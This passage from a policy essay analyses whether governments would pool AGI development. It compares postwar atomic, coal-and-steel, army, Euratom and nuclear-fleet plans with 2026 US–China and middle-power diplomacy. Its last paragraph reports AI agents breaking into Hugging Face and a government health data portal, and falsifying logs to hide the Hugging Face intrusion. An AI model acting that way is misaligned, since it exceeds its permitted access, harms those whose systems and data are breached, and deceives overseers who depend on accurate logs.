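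The partners might also try to push a member out if they could keep whatever it forfeited. Williamson describes a similar danger in commercial contracts, where a party holding a pledged asset, or "hostage," may provoke a breach or use a technicality to keep it. Leicht's rule that members lose their contributions if they leave early could create this temptation, especially late in the project, once the contributions have paid for the data centers. The project could reduce the temptation by disabling forfeited chips or giving forfeited money to an outside body, and by fully refunding any member whose partners broke the terms.

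## What states accepted and refused in earlier pools

Between 1946 and 1965, governments considered five plans for putting atomic energy, heavy industry or armed forces under a common body. They adopted two, the European Coal and Steel Community and Euratom (the European Atomic Energy Community). They never agreed on the other three, which were for international control of atomic energy, a European army and a NATO nuclear fleet. The planners mostly wanted to prevent war, avoid an arms race or contain West Germany, and thought less about what would keep members from leaving. But each plan would have changed what a member could do alone, so they give some idea of which capacities states will give up, and on what terms.

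### The atomic plans of 1946

In March 1946, a group of consultants that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote a plan for the State Department that became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. The consultants assumed that inspections alone could not prevent cheating. They therefore proposed that a new United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, own all uranium and thorium mines and every plant that could help to make a bomb. Countries could keep their research laboratories and run power stations on fuel from the Authority.

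The Authority would spread its plants over several countries, so that none could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its own soil. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* says such a seizure would clearly signal warlike intent and still leave other nations able to respond. Spreading the plants would make exit values more equal but, unlike depletion, would not make them all low. The American exit value would fall as the United States lost its monopoly. The Soviet Union, which had no large atomic plants in 1946, might have received some under the plan and could have seized them if the agreement broke down.

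The consultants also hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by adding an isotope that would make it useless for bombs. Critics attacked the idea as soon as the report became public, and it never worked as the consultants had hoped. Locks on AI chips could fail in the same way.

The United States would have given up its bombs and plants in stages, on a schedule that governments still had to negotiate. The Authority's first job would have been to take control of raw materials, which meant finding out where the Soviet Union had uranium. American plants could have kept running in the meantime. The consultants assured their government that if the plan collapsed during the transition, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons".

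Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations that June, made the proposal harder for the Soviet Union to accept. He wanted to survey Soviet resources first and to punish violators swiftly, with no Security Council member able to veto the punishment. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe the order of the stages as a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could learn Soviet secrets and then stop before it had given up much. In the three-state example, this would be like cutting B's exit value to 10 and C's to 5 while A still had 60. A's share of the pool is only 50, so A would do better to leave than to accept its own cut.

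The Soviet Union replied with its own plan, which required countries to destroy all atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect. The newspaper *Pravda* asked why the American plan let the United States go on making bombs during most of the transition. Soviet officials had reason to fear that inspectors would identify targets for an attack, and one of their scientific advisers expected the controlling agency to be American in practice. In December, ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

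*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what AI researchers have learned from this period, cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that fairer terms would have been enough, because they think any inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have looked to Stalin like a threat to his country's survival. Historians also believe he was already committed to building a bomb.

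The American and Soviet governments both thought they would do well alone. Many American officials expected their nuclear monopoly to last for years, while Stalin thought he could catch up or offset the bomb with larger armies. His forecast proved better, since the first Soviet test came about four years after the first American one. If rivals are this optimistic, a joint project has to offer them more than they would actually get from racing.

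### Coal and steel

The French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed in May 1950 that France and West Germany pool their coal and steel, which he said would make war between them "materially impossible". The treaty that six states signed in 1951 left the mines and steelworks where they were, with the same owners, so the pool was not depletion, even though Schuman's description sounds like it.

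The members gave up control over the market for coal and steel. According to CVCE's *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951), they abolished tariffs, quotas and subsidies for both products and created a High Authority of nine independent officials, no more than two from any one country. It could make binding decisions but was supposed to intervene directly in production only if "absolutely necessary". When unsold coal piled up in 1959, the High Authority asked for crisis powers to limit production, and the member governments refused.

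West Germany had less to lose than the Ruhr's place as the region's industrial center suggests, because the occupying powers already limited German steel production and an international authority divided up the Ruhr's coal and steel. West Germany gave up the partial control it had, and in return France accepted the same rules. France also got reliable access to German coal, Belgium received help for its uncompetitive mines, and Italy could keep some steel tariffs for a few years.

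Britain, then the largest coal and steel producer in Western Europe, stayed out of the European Coal and Steel Community. Prime Minister Clement Attlee told the House of Commons in June 1950 that his party would not hand the country's most vital economic forces to an authority responsible to nobody. Britain's solo option was better than anyone else's, and its government had recently nationalized the coal mines.

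The treaty that created the European Coal and Steel Community ran for 50 years and had no withdrawal clause. All six founders stayed until it expired in 2002. A member that left would have kept every mine and mill on its territory but lost free access to its neighbors' markets. The Community is therefore evidence that shared benefits can hold members together, but it provides little evidence about whether removing their solo options would do so.

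### The European army

In October 1950, the United States was pressing its allies to rearm West Germany. The French prime minister, René Pleven, proposed a European army instead, so that Germans could serve as soldiers without re-creating a German army. Under his plan, states that already had armies would contribute some units and keep the rest, but all West German forces would belong to the common army.

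The other governments negotiated this inequality away. In May 1952 the same six states signed a treaty to create a European Defence Community, which prohibited discrimination between members. The U.S. Senate's English translation, *Treaty Constituting the European Defense Community* (1952), shows how much France would have had to give up as a result. No member could have kept national forces in Europe, apart from police, a guard for the head of state and a few other exceptions. Members could have kept troops for their overseas territories, which mattered greatly to France. In wartime, NATO's supreme commander would have led the common army.

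The treaty also banned members from making weapons, including atomic ones, without a license from a commission of nine. No country could have more than two commissioners, and any decision needed at least four votes, so France could not have licensed its own bomb. Factories in a "strategically exposed" area, which in practice meant West Germany, needed the unanimous approval of the member governments to make products on a special list.

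The army would have kept soldiers of one nationality together in units of about 13,000 and mixed the nationalities in the higher commands. A state that left could have tried to take its units home, but it would have lacked much of the command and supply system. The treaty was to last 50 years and did not provide for withdrawal. In an additional declaration with France, included in the papers for the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, the American and British governments said they would regard any threat to the Community's unity as a threat to their own security. French leaders wanted this mainly to guard against Germany leaving, but it committed the two governments only to consult.

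West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg ratified the European Defence Community treaty. Italy never did, and on August 30, 1954, the French National Assembly voted 319 to 264 to end its debate without considering the text. Historians give several reasons for the French vote. Many deputies feared German rearmament in any form, and many others would not give up the national army. Britain had promised to cooperate with the Community but would not join. Stalin's death and the end of the Korean War had made a Soviet attack look less likely.

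France also turned out to have a good alternative, which let it avoid merging its army and still get limits on West Germany's. US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had threatened to reconsider the American role in European defense if the treaty failed, but the United States stayed. West Germany joined NATO in 1955 with a national army and promised not to make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. Britain promised to keep troops on the continent.

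ALCIDE (2025), a European project that explores reviving the treaty, concedes that French and Italian ratification would not be easy. France would have more to lose now that it has a nuclear arsenal, because the treaty would require it to obtain licenses for new weapons.

### Euratom and the French bomb

After the army failed, supporters of European integration turned to civilian atomic energy. Jean Monnet, who had devised the coal and steel plan, wanted the members of Euratom to use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes. This would have barred France as well as Germany from building a bomb. French officers and many deputies objected, and in 1956 Prime Minister Guy Mollet assured the National Assembly that Euratom would not prevent France from making nuclear weapons.

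The 1957 treaty restricts members less than it appears to. It makes the Community the owner of "special fissile materials", which include plutonium and enriched uranium, but only of those under its safeguards. The safeguards exclude material that a member is processing for defense or has placed in a military establishment. Users of civilian material can use and consume it without limit, so the Community's ownership resembles a right to keep track of it. The English text published by lagen.nu requires the Community to ensure that nobody diverts nuclear materials from their intended purposes, so France could use plutonium for bombs if it had declared that purpose.

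France tested its first bomb in February 1960 without leaving Euratom. It also built its own enrichment plant. Euratom's six members had considered building one together, but the others lost interest after the United States offered enriched uranium at prices a joint plant could hardly match. American offers of AI access could likewise make members lose interest in a middle-power project.

Of the five plans, only Euratom shows what happens when a member state leaves. The original treaty had no time limit or exit clause, but EU members later gained a right to withdraw, and Britain left both Euratom and the EU in 2020. Under the withdrawal agreement, ownership of fissile material in Britain passed from the Community to the companies that already had the right to use it. Britain had to set up its own safeguards system and negotiate new agreements with suppliers such as the United States and Canada,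 but it kept its reactors, fuel and nuclear weapons.

### The fleet that NATO never built

In December 1960, the United States suggested that NATO members share a nuclear force. By 1963, this Multilateral Force had become a plan for 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles. Each ship would have a crew drawn from several countries, which would make it hard for any one government to seize. The members would jointly own and pay for the fleet, and nobody could fire the missiles without American consent.

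American officials hoped the plan would make West Germany less likely to seek its own nuclear weapons. It would have taken very little from anyone else. The United States would have kept a separate arsenal of around 30,000 warheads, and Britain could have kept national forces too. West Germany had already promised not to make atomic weapons at home, so it would mainly have given up the possibility of having its own in the future. It was willing to pay up to 40 percent of the plan's cost.

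Other governments were less interested. France, which was building an independent force, opposed the plan. Britain proposed a different arrangement, and the Soviet Union objected to any German role in a nuclear force. Many Europeans also saw little point in paying for missiles that the United States could veto when American missiles already protected them. President Johnson stopped pressing for the fleet in late 1964, before the governments had agreed on a charter, so they never settled terms of withdrawal. NATO later created a nuclear planning committee, which gave West Germany a say in planning without a share in the weapons.

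### Which explanation fits best?

| Plan | What members would pool | What they would keep | Who had most to lose | Terms for leaving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic plans, 1946 | Uranium, dangerous plants and eventually bombs | Power stations and most research | The Soviet Union at first, the United States later | Balanced plants; punishment under Baruch's plan | Refused by the Soviet Union |
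| Coal and Steel Community | Control over the market | Mines, steelworks and armies | West Germany on paper | None; 50-year term | Accepted by six states; Britain stayed out |
| European Defence Community | Armies in Europe and arms licensing | Police and overseas forces | France | None; 50-year term | Refused by France |
| Euratom | Formal ownership of civilian fissile material | Reactors and nuclear weapons | France, before the military exemption | None at first; withdrawal possible later | Accepted |
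| Multilateral Force | A new nuclear fleet | Existing forces | West Germany, which would forgo a future bomb | Never agreed | Abandoned |

States might accept a pool if all members lose about the same amount, but equal rules did not produce equal losses in the European army. West Germany had no army, so it gained from rules that treated it like France, while France lost heavily. France had proposed a version that was unfair to West Germany and then rejected the fairer one. Zaidi and Dafoe similarly think that the superpowers might have found a bargain more easily in 1946 if they had been equally strong, since they could then have made matching concessions. It makes more sense to compare each state's position inside the pool with its best alternative, as the entry condition does, than to compare losses across members.

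A better predictor is whether the plan involved a capability that states considered central to their defense. The two successful plans left armies and nuclear weapons alone, unlike the other three. Four parliaments still agreed to a merged army, seemingly because their countries had poor solo options. West Germany had no army, and the other three were small countries that could not have defended themselves alone.

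The United States protected Western Europe in all four of the later cases, so the presence of an outside protector does not explain why some pools succeeded and others failed. American protection made pooling safer, because a member that gave up some of its own capacity would still have American help. It also made refusal safer. France could reject the European army in 1954 and remain under NATO's protection, despite Dulles's threat. A protector therefore helps a pool meet the entry condition only if states believe it will treat those that stay out worse than those that join.

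A rival that is already ahead affects a pool differently depending on whether it would be a member. The Soviet Union would have had to join a project with the United States while only the United States had atomic bombs. Euratom's members were all behind the United States and the Soviet Union, which gave them a reason to work together. But an outside leader can also offer members a better deal than the pool, as the United States did with enriched uranium.

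### How far five cases can go

Five cases are too few to establish a rule. An explanation that has nothing to do with the results, but divides the cases into a group of two and a group of three, has a 10 percent chance of separating the successes from the failures perfectly, because there are ten ways to make that division. Someone who tried four independent explanations of this kind would find at least one perfect match about 34 percent of the time (1 − 0.9^4). The good fit of the defense explanation could therefore be partly luck.

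The cases are also related, since the same six states took part in three of them and the planners of Euratom had just watched the European army fail. The selection leaves out looser pools such as Intelsat and plans that governments rejected before anyone wrote a treaty. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that even the Baruch Plan is a single observation that one large shock might have changed. They recommend studying how decision makers reasoned instead of relying mainly on the outcome.

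Comparing versions of the same plan gives somewhat better evidence, because the countries and most of the circumstances stay the same. France proposed a European army that let it keep part of its own, but rejected a later version that did not. It also resisted a plan for Euratom that would have ruled out a French bomb, and joined under one that allowed it. Both cases suggest that a defense exemption can determine whether a state joins. However, both involve France, and the army proposal and its rejection were four years apart, with the Korean War ending in between.

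### Where AI differs

A defense exemption would be much harder to write for AI. Euratom could treat plutonium in a military establishment differently from plutonium in a power station, since it did not aim to prevent nuclear weapons. In a joint AGI project, a large military cluster outside the pool could train frontier models, so exempting it would give the member its solo option back. The project could let armies run finished models on their own chips but prohibit them from training new ones. This would satisfy governments only if they trusted the project to keep supplying models good enough for their defense.

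The economic stakes are higher for AI than they were for atomic energy. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that AI was already a major economic technology when they wrote, while the value of atomic energy was still uncertain in the 1940s. Pooling AI would affect industry, as the Coal and Steel Community did, and defense, as the European army would have. This probably makes states more reluctant to pool it, but it also means a project could offer members more in return.

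*Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) describes nuclear energy as a well-defined set of techniques that use specific, unevenly distributed materials. An agency that controlled uranium would control much of what a bomb program needs. AI chips are somewhat similar, but AI methods spread more easily and private companies do most of the work. *Silicon Sovereigns* adds that international organizations are often badly suited to involving companies directly. The Coal and Steel Community may be a better model here, since its High Authority dealt directly with firms and consulted a committee with equal numbers of producers, workers and buyers.

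Zaidi and Dafoe also think being behind matters more in AI than in nuclear weapons. A country that can retaliate after a nuclear attack gains little from more bombs, so France could get much of the benefit of a solo program from a small arsenal. But they see no obvious point at which better AI stops adding to a country's power. If they are right, a small national AI program would protect a middle power less than a small nuclear arsenal did, so the middle power would give up less by joining a pool. The leading state would have more reason to stay out, because it could keep adding to its advantage.

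## What governments would accept now

A government can cooperate with others on AI without giving up much, by reporting accidents, accepting limits on its models or helping to pay for shared data centers. Depletion requires it to give up far more. In the second half of 2026, the United States and China agreed to warn each other about accidents, but neither offered to give up any of its own capacity.

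### Accident alerts

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, proposed that the two countries set up a system to alert each other to serious AI incidents. The talks did not cover American export controls on chips, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to an alert channel at their summit later that month. According to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House said the two countries would hold another round of the dialogue by November.

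It is unclear whether that second meeting took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave its date as November 27. But in early December, Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which relays the *South China Morning Post*, described the status of both the dialogue and the alert channel as unclear. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, apparently did not meet about them at November's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen either. The best guide to the agenda is therefore Bessent's earlier statement, in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them.

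Before even the alert channel could work, both governments would have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents and then agree on which ones are serious enough to pass on, says Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Britain is considering a law that would require such reports, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026).

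Governments would learn about each other's accidents from alerts, but very little about how many chips the other has or where they are. Alerts would therefore help little with the verification that depletion requires, though they might build some of the trust it also needs.

### Limits on models

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. He calls the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that people have to watch. MAGIC would be the kind of regulation he rejects. MacAskill's proposed project might suit him better because the United States would largely control it, but foreign leaders could still switch off American data centers.

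At home, the Trump administration relies on promises from companies. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that Trump and six technology executives had signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Under such an accord, each company keeps its own chips and researchers, so it could still try to build AGI alone.

The administration has been much more willing to restrict who may use American models. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, in June, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. According to Brookings, Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended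 both models for everyone until the government lifted the order. The government also temporarily barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public.

The US government will limit American models when it sees a security reason. But it imposed its past limits alone and could lift them whenever it liked, whereas in a joint project it would need its partners' consent to lift a limit.

China's public position is friendlier to international rules. Its foreign ministry wants countries to govern AI mainly through the United Nations, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). But China might still be unwilling to slow its own industry. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that could go beyond their design limits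 or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace. Neither was announcing government policy, but China does not yet have a comprehensive AI law that could impose a limit.

In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed on one limit. According to Bessent, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), AI should not start major military actions unless a human is involved. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The agreement covers only how armies use AI, so both countries could keep it and still train any model they wanted.

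Middle powers have asked for more. In October 2026, 20 countries and the EU, led by Norway and Finland, called for measures to control frontier models. The signatories include Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Chatham House describes the statement as "just a call to action", though perhaps a promising one. Britain did not sign, but its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN General Assembly that Britain would lead work on a global AI agreement.

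Most of the training such measures would restrict takes place in the United States and China. The signatories would gain some safety and give up little, because few of them could train a frontier model anyway. So their support for limits is weak evidence that they would hand over something they valued.

### Shared infrastructure

The United States already leads Pax Silica, a group meant to secure the supply of minerals, chips, computing power and AI models. Its 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the EU. The United States may start requiring signatories to stay out of competing groups. Under a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August and described by Brookings, signatories could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The main target seems to be the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China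 launched in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan has joined both groups.

The draft does not name China, so its wording could also cover a joint project among middle powers. Reuters could not determine whether the State Department would send the letter. If the department did, a country like Japan would have to weigh the possible loss of its place in Pax Silica before joining any middle-power pool, which would make the entry condition harder to meet.

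Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build secure, democratic AI as well as govern it. This goes further than the October statement, because countries that build together have to share money or machines. But such a coalition would not necessarily stop Canada from building AI alone.

The EU is offering public money for shared AI infrastructure. In July 2026, the European Commission invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories. The EU and national governments would provide up to €10 billion, and the Commission hopes for at least €20 billion from private investors. Brookings says the public commitment has shrunk over the past 18 months. Member states are evidently willing to share costs, but they still compete over which of them will host the machines and whose company will lead.

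Japan and South Korea are paying for national programs. Noetra, the Japanese initiative, has attracted investment from 44 companies and organizations. South Korea's government supports several competing groups of companies. The South Korean science ministry says Epoch AI added four Korean models from the first half of 2026 to its list of notable models. These programs are still well behind the American and Chinese ones, but under depletion a member would have to give up this kind of capacity.

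### National capacity

None of these statements and agreements, as reported, endorses an exclusive joint project. They also don't commit any government to surrender chips, move its researchers abroad or stop frontier training at home.

The United States is instead trying to reduce China's solo option from outside. On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, it announced new export rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centers. Shipments of these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a license, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute by renting it abroad and another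 7 percent from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

If the United States closed both routes completely, China would have about 60 percent of the advanced compute it would otherwise have. By the formula for recovery time, this would delay China by three to six months, depending on whether the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold or threefold a year. Depletion inside a joint project would have to cause a much longer delay.

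Unlike depletion, export controls lower what a state can expect from a race before it decides whether to join a project, so in principle they could help meet the entry condition. But the United States has offered China no project to join. The controls also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, much as American launch conditions helped persuade Europe to build Ariane. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy with a license, while they develop their own. He thinks the Chinese chips are "probably many years behind".

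### Why dependence pulls in both directions

The June cutoff gave middle powers a reason to pool resources, since a joint effort would give them AI that Washington could not switch off. Brookings thinks even a project limited to industrial AI and robotics would need several hundred billion dollars, while the most plausible European and national funds could provide only tens of billions.

The episode also gave them a reason to keep some resources of their own. A government that has just lost access to a foreign model will want to know who could cut it off from a joint one. If it has surrendered its chips, it will still be dependent, but on its new partners instead of the United States.

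Brookings recommends a compromise that it calls "modular sovereignty". Countries would share what requires scale, such as major training runs, computing infrastructure and some research. They would keep national and commercial control over applications and over where and how they use AI. Governments and companies could build their own models on the shared base. Governments would probably accept this more readily than depletion. But it would preserve much of a member's exit value, because a state that left could take the models it had built on that base.

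Uncertainty about AI is another reason to keep a fallback. Winter-Levy and his co-authors argue that a middle power's best strategy depends on how fast AI advances and how far the best models lead cheap alternatives. If the gap is small, a country can do well by using whatever is available. If progress is fast and the gap is large, it may need leverage over the United States, such as control of a component that American chipmakers cannot replace. They recommend keeping options open where the right choice is unclear. Under depletion, governments would have to give up one of those options permanently before they know how fast AI will advance or how large the gap will be.

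### What a crisis would change

Supporters of a joint project can reply, as MacAskill does, that governments will change their positions once they believe superintelligence is near. A serious accident might also change them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council expects deadly mistakes with military AI to continue "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". Some American politicians already want much stricter rules. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

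The counterargument is that governments will want their own AGI more as it seems closer. Winter-Levy and his co-authors expect the United States to restrict foreign access more aggressively if progress speeds up, because its security agencies will try to limit the distribution of models with greater military value. China may not want to pool its AI either. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. He thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be near the most that the two countries' relationship allows.

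An accident and a breakthrough would affect a leading state differently, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that controlling AGI is worth 100 and that the leading state has a 60 percent chance of winning a race if there is no catastrophe. A joint project would give it half of the value. It puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent in a race and 5 percent in the project, and counts a catastrophe as a loss of *L*. Racing is then worth

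0.9 × 0.6 × 100 − 0.1 × *L* = 54 − 0.1*L*,

and joining is worth

0.95 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.05 × *L* = 47.5 − 0.05*L*.

The state prefers to join if *L* is above 130. The table shows how news would change that threshold.

| What the leading state now believes | It joins if *L* is above |
|---|---|
| No change | 130 |
| AGI is worth twice as much | 260 |
| The race is riskier (20%), but the project is not | 3 |
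| Both are riskier (20% and 15%) | 110 |

Evidence that AGI will be more valuable makes the leading state less willing to join. An accident makes it much more willing, but only if it believes that a joint project would have avoided the accident. If it concludes that nobody can build such systems safely, the accident hardly strengthens the case for joining, and a halt like the one Scher and colleagues propose may look better than joining or building alone.

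A state that is behind would react differently to a breakthrough. If it had a 20 percent chance of winning the race and could get 30 percent of the project's value, it would prefer to join however large *L* was, and a bigger prize would strengthen that preference. Evidence of imminent AGI could therefore bring in the middle powers while driving away the United States, which has the most to contribute. The example leaves out the fear of being defeated by the winner, which might make even the leading state more willing to share.

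In the summer of 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and falsified logs to hide it, according to VOA, citing Reuters. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Within months, the United States and China had agreed to set up an alert channel, and 20 countries and the EU had called for controls on frontier models. The incidents may have contributed to both. But The Straits Times reports that in September Trump was still reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A disaster that killed many people might persuade him, but these incidents did not come close to persuading the United States or China to give up its own program.
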